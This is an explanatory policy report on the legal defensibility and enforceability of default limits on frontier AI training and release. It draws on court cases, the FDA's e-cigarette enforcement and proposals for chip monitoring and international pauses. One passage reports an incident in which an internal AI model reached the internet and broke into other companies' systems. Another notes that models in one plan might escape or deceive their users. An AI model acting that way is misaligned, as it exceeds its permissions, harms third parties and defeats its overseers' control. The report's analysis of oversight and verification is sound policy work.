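Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applies this test leniently. In 2001 it accepted an instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health, and in 2025 it declined to make the test stricter. A law that required an AI authority to approve plans that reduce named catastrophic risks to a reasonable level would very likely pass the test.

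A restriction is harder to defend when the agency relies on an old law, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* concludes that no existing agency has clear power to license frontier models generally. It also casts doubt on whether a president could keep models off the market using the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence.

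In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended forty years of *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Suppose Fennick splits its training into three stages to stay under the threshold, as in the earlier example, and the statute doesn't define "training run". Before 2024, the authority could have added the stages together and expected a court to accept that reading if it was reasonable. Now Fennick wins if it persuades the judge that each stage is a separate run. The change can also help people who want strict rules, because judges no longer have to accept a lenient agency's reading either.

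Congress can avoid much of this by expressly giving the agency power to define a term, which *Loper Bright* still allows, or by defining the term itself. A default limit with its threshold written in the statute leaves less for judges to interpret than an instruction to restrict "dangerous" models.

### The drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting a huge spill. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships, and other companies sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010).

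The judge applied the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions. An agency must examine the evidence and connect it to its decision. The department's report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium began at 500 feet. The report did not analyze whether the other 33 operations were unsafe. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower order, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules. The report also implied that outside experts had endorsed its recommendations, but eight of them publicly rejected the blanket moratorium.

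Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the moratorium, saying that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause (Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*). Guest's point is sound when the cause is unknown and other aircraft may share it. But the department had to make that argument in its own record, and it hadn't explained why all 33 operations might share the fault.

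An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium on 8 July (ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010)). Four days later Salazar issued a new one with a longer explanation and kept it in place until October. The judge held the department in contempt for this (ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011)), but an appeals court later reversed that finding. Although the companies had won within four weeks, most new deepwater drilling stayed suspended for more than four months.

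If Congress had ordered the same moratorium, the companies would probably have lost. Congress doesn't have to compile a record or explain its choices when it regulates business. A court asks only whether any conceivable set of facts could justify the law. Congress could therefore set the threshold at 10^26 operations without explaining why it should exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models, whereas an agency would need a good explanation. Congress loses this advantage if the law restricts speech, because judges then examine its reasons and evidence too.

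Courts can still review the decisions that officials make under a statutory ban. If the authority refused Fennick's plan, it would have to connect its refusal to the evidence, just as Salazar had to. Congress can remove this kind of review, and has done so for most export-control decisions. That is one reason the June 2026 letter to Anthropic is harder to challenge than the drilling moratorium was.

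### Hearings and deadlines

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process. A general ban on large training runs doesn't require a hearing for each developer, because the Supreme Court held in 1915 that people affected by a general rule must rely on the political process. But when the authority decides on Fennick's own plan, the company has a stronger claim to notice of the objections, a chance to answer them and an impartial decision-maker.

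Fennick can demand more process if it already holds a licence. A company that only hopes for one has a weak claim, but a licence holder usually gets a hearing before losing it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards, as when officials seize rotten food. *Governing AI R&D* therefore advises Congress to state when a developer's entitlement begins and to make licences expire unless renewed.

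Due process sets no fixed deadline for a decision. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to act within a reasonable time, and a court can order a late agency to decide. But the court usually can't order the agency to grant approval, so Fennick would still be waiting for it.

Fennick also needs to know the rules. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the White House's unpublished framework for AI models as a licensing system in practice. A developer can hardly contest a standard it has never seen. Criminal bans must be especially clear, so prosecutors might struggle to enforce the Sanders–Casar bill's 20-year sentences against someone whose system merely "could lead to" superintelligence.

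### When a moratorium costs the government money

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe sought compensation for two building moratoria that lasted 32 months in total. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that a temporary ban isn't automatically a taking. Courts must instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism.

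Sanders's ban on new data centres resembles the Tahoe case most closely. The ban has no end date, and the owners of half-finished buildings would have a serious claim after a year or two.

Fennick's claim over a training ban is weaker because it can use its chips for other work. If all 100,000 chips sat idle for 32 months, Fennick would lose about $4.6 billion at the earlier price of $2 an hour, but it could recover much of that by using them to serve customers. Courts also protect land more than goods. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed a ban on selling eagle feathers that people already owned, because the owners could still keep and display them.

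A law that makes developers hand over weights could also lead to claims for compensation, because trade secrets are property. In 1984 the Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing secret data that the government had promised to keep confidential. An AI law should therefore say plainly what officials may do with the weights. A developer that wins a compensation claim normally gets money while the restriction stays in force.

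### Why one chamber can't lift the limit

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the Justice Department suspended his deportation. The law let either house of Congress cancel such a decision, and the House of Representatives did so in 1975. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only if both houses pass the same text and present it to the president.

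An AI statute therefore can't let the Senate alone end a pause, or let the House alone keep one after an agency has lifted it. California's nuclear law can give a single chamber such a power at one stage because the federal rule doesn't govern state legislatures. Congress may still make an agency report its decision and wait, say, 60 days before it takes effect, which gives both houses time to pass a law. Congress may also require a new statute to end a limit, as the data centre bill does.

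The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already gives Congress a fast procedure for cancelling an agency's rules. The procedure satisfies *Chadha* because both houses must vote and the president must sign or be overridden. The Act treats a cancelled rule as though it had never taken effect. If a statute paused AI training "until safety rules exist", cancelling the rules could therefore bring the pause back, even if legislators had meant to help developers.

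### What remains after a developer wins

A court that finds part of a law invalid usually tries to save the rest. It asks whether the remaining parts can work alone and whether Congress would still have wanted them. A severability clause, which provides that the other parts stay in force if a court strikes one down, creates a strong presumption that Congress would have. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the one-house veto but left the attorney general's power intact, so Chadha could stay.

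A challenger can win in court and still be bound by the restriction. A 1991 law banned most automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 Congress made an exception for collecting debts owed to the government. Political consultants argued that favouring debt collectors over political callers violated the First Amendment. In 2020 the Supreme Court agreed, but it struck down the exception and kept the ban, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls. Lipton's argument that a harsh default discourages lawsuits depends on courts striking down one part of a statute and keeping the rest, as the Court did here.

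The table shows how different rulings would affect Fennick.

| What the court decides | Fennick's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| The authority refused the plan without adequate reasons | May not train or release; the authority must decide again |
| The approval rules are invalid, but the ban can stand without them | May not train or release until valid rules exist |
| The approval rules are invalid, and the ban can't stand without them | May train and release |
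| The ban on release violates free speech, but the ban on training is separable | May release a finished model, but may not start a new large run |
| The court suspends the law for Fennick while the case continues | May train and release for now; its rivals may not unless they sue too |

The last result follows from a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limits most injunctions to the people who sued.

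A severability clause can't save a ban that is unconstitutional without an approval system. If a court strikes down that system, nobody can get permission to release a large model, and the remaining ban looks much more like censorship than the licence requirement did. Congress should therefore make the fallback rules for a late agency apply in this case too, and allow release after, say, 120 days unless a judge orders otherwise.

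Congress did something similar in a 1985 law that cut spending automatically if the deficit was too large. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the official the law chose to order the cuts couldn't do so, because Congress could remove that official. The law's fallback then applied, which required both houses to pass the cuts and the president to sign them. The law survived, but the cuts no longer happened by default. A fallback clause needs as much care as the main rule, since opponents may find it easier to trigger the fallback than to repeal the law.

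### State restrictions and federal law

States can also pass default restrictions, as long as they don't conflict with a valid federal law or the Constitution. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. California could probably impose restrictions on releasing a model to Californians on similar grounds. It would have much more trouble forbidding a developer to train a model in Texas.

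President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly for interfering with interstate commerce. The task force can't displace a state law without winning in court (Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled. A Utah bill on frontier AI failed after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

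If a state defends its law against a challenge, the law stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Starting 1 August 2026, Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before that date. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed and hadn't shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026)). xAI has appealed, and the refusal is weak evidence about whether the ban violates free speech.

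Congress could override state laws, but as of early December it hadn't passed a general law to do so. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state ban on release without approval doesn't clearly fall into any of these areas, but developers would argue that it does if approval depended on an audit. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed changes that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). A state approval requirement would probably survive with those changes. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to them, and Democrats will control both houses from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy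 Roundup* (2026).

Industry groups want one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. At a debate on 1 December, a Utah legislator proposed that Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave issues like fraud and child safety to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That division makes sense for frontier models, as long as Congress legislates. If Congress overrode state approval rules without writing its own, Fennick would face no approval requirement.

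### Proportionality in the EU

EU courts ask whether a measure suits its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether its burdens are excessive. They apply this full test to legislation, whereas American courts apply a lenient test to business laws. But EU courts give EU lawmakers wide latitude on complex technical questions and usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

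In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on feeding farm animals an antibiotic that might have made human infections harder to treat. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the science was unsettled. The court held that the EU could act before it had full proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. An AI restriction would be more likely to survive if lawmakers had published a risk assessment, considered narrower limits and scheduled a review. A ban would be harder to defend as necessary if nobody could ever meet the conditions for lifting it.

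When EU judges annul a law, they can keep its effects in place until lawmakers replace it, so a default restriction could continue for a time even after its opponents won in court.

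## Would developers comply without active enforcement?

The largest AI developers would probably obey a default restriction if they expected the government to enforce it, because they are few, rich and easy to find. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be much harder to control. A statute can make unapproved work unlawful without any official decision, but officials still have to notice a breach and choose to act on it.

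Companies need FDA authorisation to sell a new e-cigarette in the United States, but officials mostly didn't act when they noticed unauthorised sales. In December 2025, unauthorised products made up 69 per cent of recorded e-cigarette sales by value.

### Thousands of illegal e-cigarettes

The FDA brought e-cigarettes under its tobacco rules on 8 August 2016, when many were already on sale. It let those products stay on the market and repeatedly postponed the date by which their makers had to apply for authorization, until health groups sued and a federal court imposed a deadline. Companies that applied by 9 September 2020 could keep selling for another year, according to *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*.

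The FDA counted applications for about 8 million products in the year to September 2020 and 17.4 million in the following year, more than 17 million of them from one company. RTTNews's *FDA takes action on 93 of deemed new tobacco product applications* (2021) reported that the agency had acted on 93 per cent of applications, but some of the best-selling brands were still waiting. By May 2026 it had acted on applications for nearly 27 million tobacco products, according to Koplow's *CTP Acting Director Statement* (2026). Shops could lawfully sell 45 e-cigarette products, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026). More than 6,000 others were on sale without authorisation.

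The illegal share of e-cigarette sales has fallen since March 2024, when it was 86%, according to Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products*. Much of the fall probably came from the authorisation in 2025 of Juul, which had about a fifth of the market. The FDA had refused Juul's application in June 2022, but Juul stayed on sale during its appeal, according to *Cross-sectional comparison of sociodemographic and tobacco use characteristics of U.S. adults*. The fall is therefore weak evidence that illegal products left the shops.

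Sellers blame the FDA's backlog. Mannion (2026), who lobbies for convenience stores, argues that the FDA hasn't authorised enough products to meet demand. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, two of the largest tobacco companies, complain in court that reviews run far past the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market, as Capriel (2026) reports in *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The delays are real, but they can't explain why some companies never applied. In 2021 the FDA sent 170 warning letters to firms that had together listed more than 17 million products with the agency but submitted no applications for them.

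Officials also chose not to enforce the rule against many companies that did apply. On 8 May 2026 the FDA announced that enforcement against unauthorised products would generally be a low priority if it had accepted and filed their applications, meaning it had found enough information to begin a scientific review. The products remain illegal, as National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) stresses. But the FDA has turned part of Congress's approval regime into something close to a filing requirement without any change in the statute, because in practice a company can now get most of the benefit of an authorisation by submitting a complete application.

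Some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of this policy the night before it came out (Associated Press, *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). Industry lobbyists close to the White House had complained for months about the FDA's commissioner, and large tobacco companies had given millions to political committees that support President Trump. Paediatricians, health groups and parents have sued over the policy (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). In October a vaping trade group and two manufacturers asked to join the case on the government's side (Curley, *Vape Group, Makers Want In On FDA E-Cig Enforcement Suit*, 2026).

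Imports make enforcement even harder. Most American teenagers who vape use unauthorised fruit and candy flavours, which typically come in cheap disposable devices from China, according to Associated Press' *FDA announces its first OK of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults* (2026). A foreign factory has little reason to heed a warning letter, and a small importer can close and reopen under another name. *Most E-Cigarettes Sold in the U.S. Are Illegal*, a summary of a GAO report from March 2026, counts 88 civil and criminal actions by the Justice Department since fiscal year 2022, or about one for every 70 illegal products.

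The restriction had some effect. Teenage vaping is at its lowest level in more than ten years, and the Associated Press notes that people credit the FDA's mass refusals, along with other measures, for part of the decline. The pandemic and new state laws also contributed. Even a badly enforced ban can keep products out of cautious shops and discourage investment in new ones.

### Few developers, many downloads

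An AI authority overseeing five to ten frontier developers might receive 20 applications a year, rather than 26 million, unless the law treated every small variation of a model as a new product. A frontier developer also couldn't disappear the way a small importer can, because it has well-known offices, thousands of employees who might report a breach, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today through the threat of legal action alone, without new technology.

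The threat has to be large, though. Suppose a company gains G by breaking the rule, d is the chance that officials find out, s is the chance that they then punish it, and F is what the punishment costs. A company that cares only about money will obey if

dsF > G

With e-cigarettes, d was close to 1, because anyone could see the products in a shop, but s was tiny. In the earlier example, Fennick would gain $864 million by resuming training six months early. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would total only about $180 million over those six months, so Fennick would profit from a breach even if punishment were certain. If the chances of detection and of punishment after detection were each 50%, the penalty would have to exceed about $3.5 billion to make a breach unprofitable. Prison terms for executives, or a court order that stopped sales, would probably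 work better than a fine.

Officials' freedom not to enforce the restriction is the part of the e-cigarette case most likely to recur with AI. A government that buys frontier models and wants to stay ahead of China could announce that it won't prioritise cases against developers whose safety plans are awaiting approval. Congress could limit this freedom by letting state attorneys general ask a court to enforce the restriction.

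The law could also require companies other than the developer to check for approval. Sixteen American states have passed directory laws, which restrict sales of e-cigarettes according to the status of their FDA applications. An AI law could similarly require a public list of approved models and forbid cloud companies to host any other model above the threshold. Most cloud companies would rather refuse one customer than risk their own business, so the restriction would often work without a prosecution.

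Open-weight models resemble the imported disposables. Once a foreign developer publishes the weights of an unapproved model, Americans can download them without a customs check. The government could still stop large companies from hosting or selling access to the model, but it couldn't find everyone who runs a copy on private hardware. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the American frontier by about eight months. If American developers had to wait for approval, some customers would switch to unreviewed foreign models.

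Training a frontier model is easier to police than possessing one, because training still takes a great many chips at one site or a few connected sites. A restriction that stops a dangerous open-weight model before training is therefore much more likely to work than a ban on using it afterwards. Stopping models from being trained abroad requires foreign governments to cooperate.

### Making a breach visible

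Unapproved AI use inside an AI company is harder for officials to detect than illegal e-cigarettes in a shop, because nobody outside the company can see which models its staff use. The table compares four ways to help officials see this use or to stop unapproved work automatically.

| Method | Readiness | What it can show or stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from data centres and cloud providers | Could begin as soon as a law required them | Who controls large numbers of chips, and for how long | What the chips are doing; powerful models that need little computing |
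| Evaluators inside companies | Could begin on a small scale, but few people are qualified | Internal use, test results and safety decisions | Anything the company keeps from them |
| Monitoring of chips' workloads | Early research and prototypes | Whether declared chips are training models or serving customers | Undeclared chips; the dangers of a permitted workload |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Not ready for general use | Work on chips whose licence has run out | How a licensed chip is used; older chips without the mechanism |

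*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring sellers of computing power to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. IFP wants chipmakers to keep track of their buyers so that the government can maintain a register. Such records would cover foreign developers too. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

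These reports are weakest for a developer that owns its data centres, because it would be reporting on itself. Officials could compare its figures with chip sales and electricity use, which would reveal an undeclared data centre but not an unapproved experiment inside a declared one. The reports would also miss a developer that trained a powerful model on few chips.

Evaluators inside the company would have the best view of internal use. IFP proposes placing staff from the federal testing centre in frontier companies, though the centre would first need far more people. Existing reporting laws leave a large gap. By IFP's reading, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. An evaluator with regular access to logs and staff might well have learned of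 it. The law should make that access compulsory so that it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

Several technologies could check what chips do without exposing a company's secrets. A meter on a data centre's power supply can help show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. IFP says that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on such verification, and that most of the promising ideas don't have working prototypes yet.

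Supporters of a slowdown are more hopeful. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. Astral Codex Ten's author helped write one of the plans that depend on this technology and has recommended grants to groups developing it, so the one-to-two-year estimate may be optimistic. Meanwhile, governments could use older methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors with access to the buildings could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

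A chip that needs a digital licence to run would come closest to making the restriction automatic. The authority would license a certain amount of work, and the chip would stop once it had done that much. If officials did nothing, the chip would stay off, so no prosecutor would have to take on a powerful company. Al Ramiah and colleagues include this kind of offline licensing in their proposed "pause button", but concede that not all of their mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

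Automatic refusal would also make an agency's mistakes much more harmful. If the licensing office closed during a budget dispute, a hospital's AI service could stop along with Fennick's training run. The authority could give long licences to chips that serve customers and short ones to chips used for training, but it would need a reliable way to tell the two uses apart. Whoever controlled the licences could also use them to punish a company for its opinions, so the law would have to provide for independent control over refusals.

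### Approval on paper

A company can comply with every formal requirement and still do little for safety. One e-cigarette company filed applications for 17 million products, so filing evidently required little. If Fennick's safety plan promised "appropriate safeguards" once risks became "significant", nobody could show that the company had broken its promise. An approvable plan should name the test, the result that requires action, what the company will then do and which executive is responsible. One sensible feature of the FDA's 2026 policy is that a product becomes a low enforcement priority only after the agency finds its application fit for review.

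If developers choose and pay their own auditors, lenient auditors are a similar risk. The authority could instead assign auditors, as Governor Newsom's panel suggested, and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. It could also have government staff repeat a sample of each auditor's tests.

The approval standard may suit incumbents better than the public. Major tobacco companies backed the state directory laws, which supporters promoted as a way to reduce illicit products and youth vaping. The laws may do that, but they also remove competitors' products from the shelves, and most of the e-cigarettes the FDA has authorised come from large manufacturers. In AI, a leading developer could persuade the authority to copy its internal procedures into the standard, and rivals would then have to follow procedures designed for another company's models. A high cost alone doesn't prove regulatory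 capture, since protecting model weights from foreign spies is expensive. The authority should specify the result it wants and let developers show that a different method achieves it.

Politicians can change how a regulator applies a standard without changing the standard's wording. In February 2026, a deputy to the FDA's commissioner blocked what would have been the first authorisation of fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, which the agency's reviewers supported. The FDA authorised them in May, after the industry had appealed to Trump for months. A later agency memo raised doubts about that decision. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) summarised the memo as finding the fruit flavours "not significantly better" than tobacco ones. An AI authority could make such pressure easier to spot by publishing its reviewers' recommendation with every final decision.

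An unwritten standard is also vulnerable in court. In August 2026 a federal appeals court overturned FDA refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court held that the repeated refusals amounted to a rule, which the FDA should have opened to public comment (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). A different appeals court rejected another company's challenge in November (Curley, 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales*), so the law remains unsettled. An AI authority could avoid much of this risk by consulting on its approval standard before it refuses anyone.

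### Moving abroad

A restriction on release can still apply to a developer that moves abroad. If the law covers anyone who offers a model to Americans, Fennick gains little by opening an office in another country unless it gives up the American market. A restriction on training applies only where the government has power over the data centres or the company. Moving a whole frontier developer would be slow, and the US government could block exports of the chips it needed, but renting computing power abroad is much easier.

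Foreign rivals are a bigger problem than emigration. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

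Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. His argument gets some support from an industry estimate, cited by IFP, that the American lead would grow by about seven months if Chinese companies could no longer train their models on the outputs of American ones. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead in a pause than a simple comparison suggests, but Chinese developers would continue to make progress.

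### A halt until alignment works

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and let people keep using existing models. Fennick's planned run is 300 times the upper limit, and even GPT-4's was 20 times the limit.

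Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to declared chips.

The agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. The proposal presents this as undesirable but necessary, because better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate of about threefold a year, a run at the lower threshold could match today's run at the upper one in a little over four years, without approval. Restrictions on research are harder to verify than chip counts, since researchers can carry ideas in their heads. Verification would rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers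 and the fact that fairly few people have the right skills.

The halt has no end date and could last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions are sensible, but their exact terms remain open. "Broad agreement" could mean anything from a majority of experts to near unanimity, and a government that wanted to keep the halt could always find a dissenter to justify doing so.

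The paper acknowledges that its plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the plan's monitoring powers. It answers that uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more. It also admits that the political will doesn't exist, and proposes starting with transparency measures. The most serious difficulty may be meeting the condition for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would have to learn how to control superintelligence without building models much stronger than today's, and the paper regards using such models for this research as an irresponsible gamble.

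### Plan A and the problem of compute

The AI Futures Project accepts more of that gamble. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of events called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group expects a gridlocked Congress and tension with China to stand in the way. It puts the chance that something like the plan happens at between 5 and 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

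Both governments would first find the existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other government could audit. New chips would go only to licensed buyers. By the proposal's estimate, the governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to start a runaway acceleration of AI progress, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Companies would publish their training methods, so outsiders could look for dangerous practices as well as hidden runs.

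The two countries would raise a common ceiling on capability, then stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Closely guarded models at that level would help to solve alignment. The exit condition for the pause is great confidence that the solution works, which researchers reach around 2040 in the scenario. If they hadn't solved the problem, the pause could continue indefinitely. Compared with MIRI's agreement, Plan A gives researchers far better tools to meet its exit condition, but it creates systems that might escape or deceive the people using them.

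To discourage cheating, each country would keep its data centres where the other could destroy them. American chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. This form of chip licensing could make refusal partly automatic, but if a computer sent the messages on a schedule, somebody would still have to decide to stop them.

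In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought doubts that anyone would comply without active enforcement. If the United States broke the deal, China could disable American chips, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Forethought also objects that the plan lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration five times as fast, one that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. It might be over before officials agreed on what they were seeing.

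Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. That would make a breakdown less explosive, and governments could add chips later if the approach failed. But stolen software can help a secret project in a way that a monitored data centre can't. Forethought also concedes that smaller, cleverer models may be harder to understand than large ones that reason in plain language.

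Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that China may feel no need for such an intrusive agreement, and that the monitoring would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. It also notes that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make models learn on the job, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree. A reply defending the plan agrees that a better procedure would be good but argues that even an improvised deal would be safer than an unrestricted race.

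The treaty could fill part of that gap with a default rule that forbids any disputed training method until both governments approve it. If negotiations failed, the method would stay banned and the data centres would stay intact. But either government could then block a harmless discovery to hold back the other's companies, which would give the other government a reason to leave the treaty. Such vetoes would be harder to justify if the objecting government had to publicly identify a specific danger and a test that would settle the dispute.
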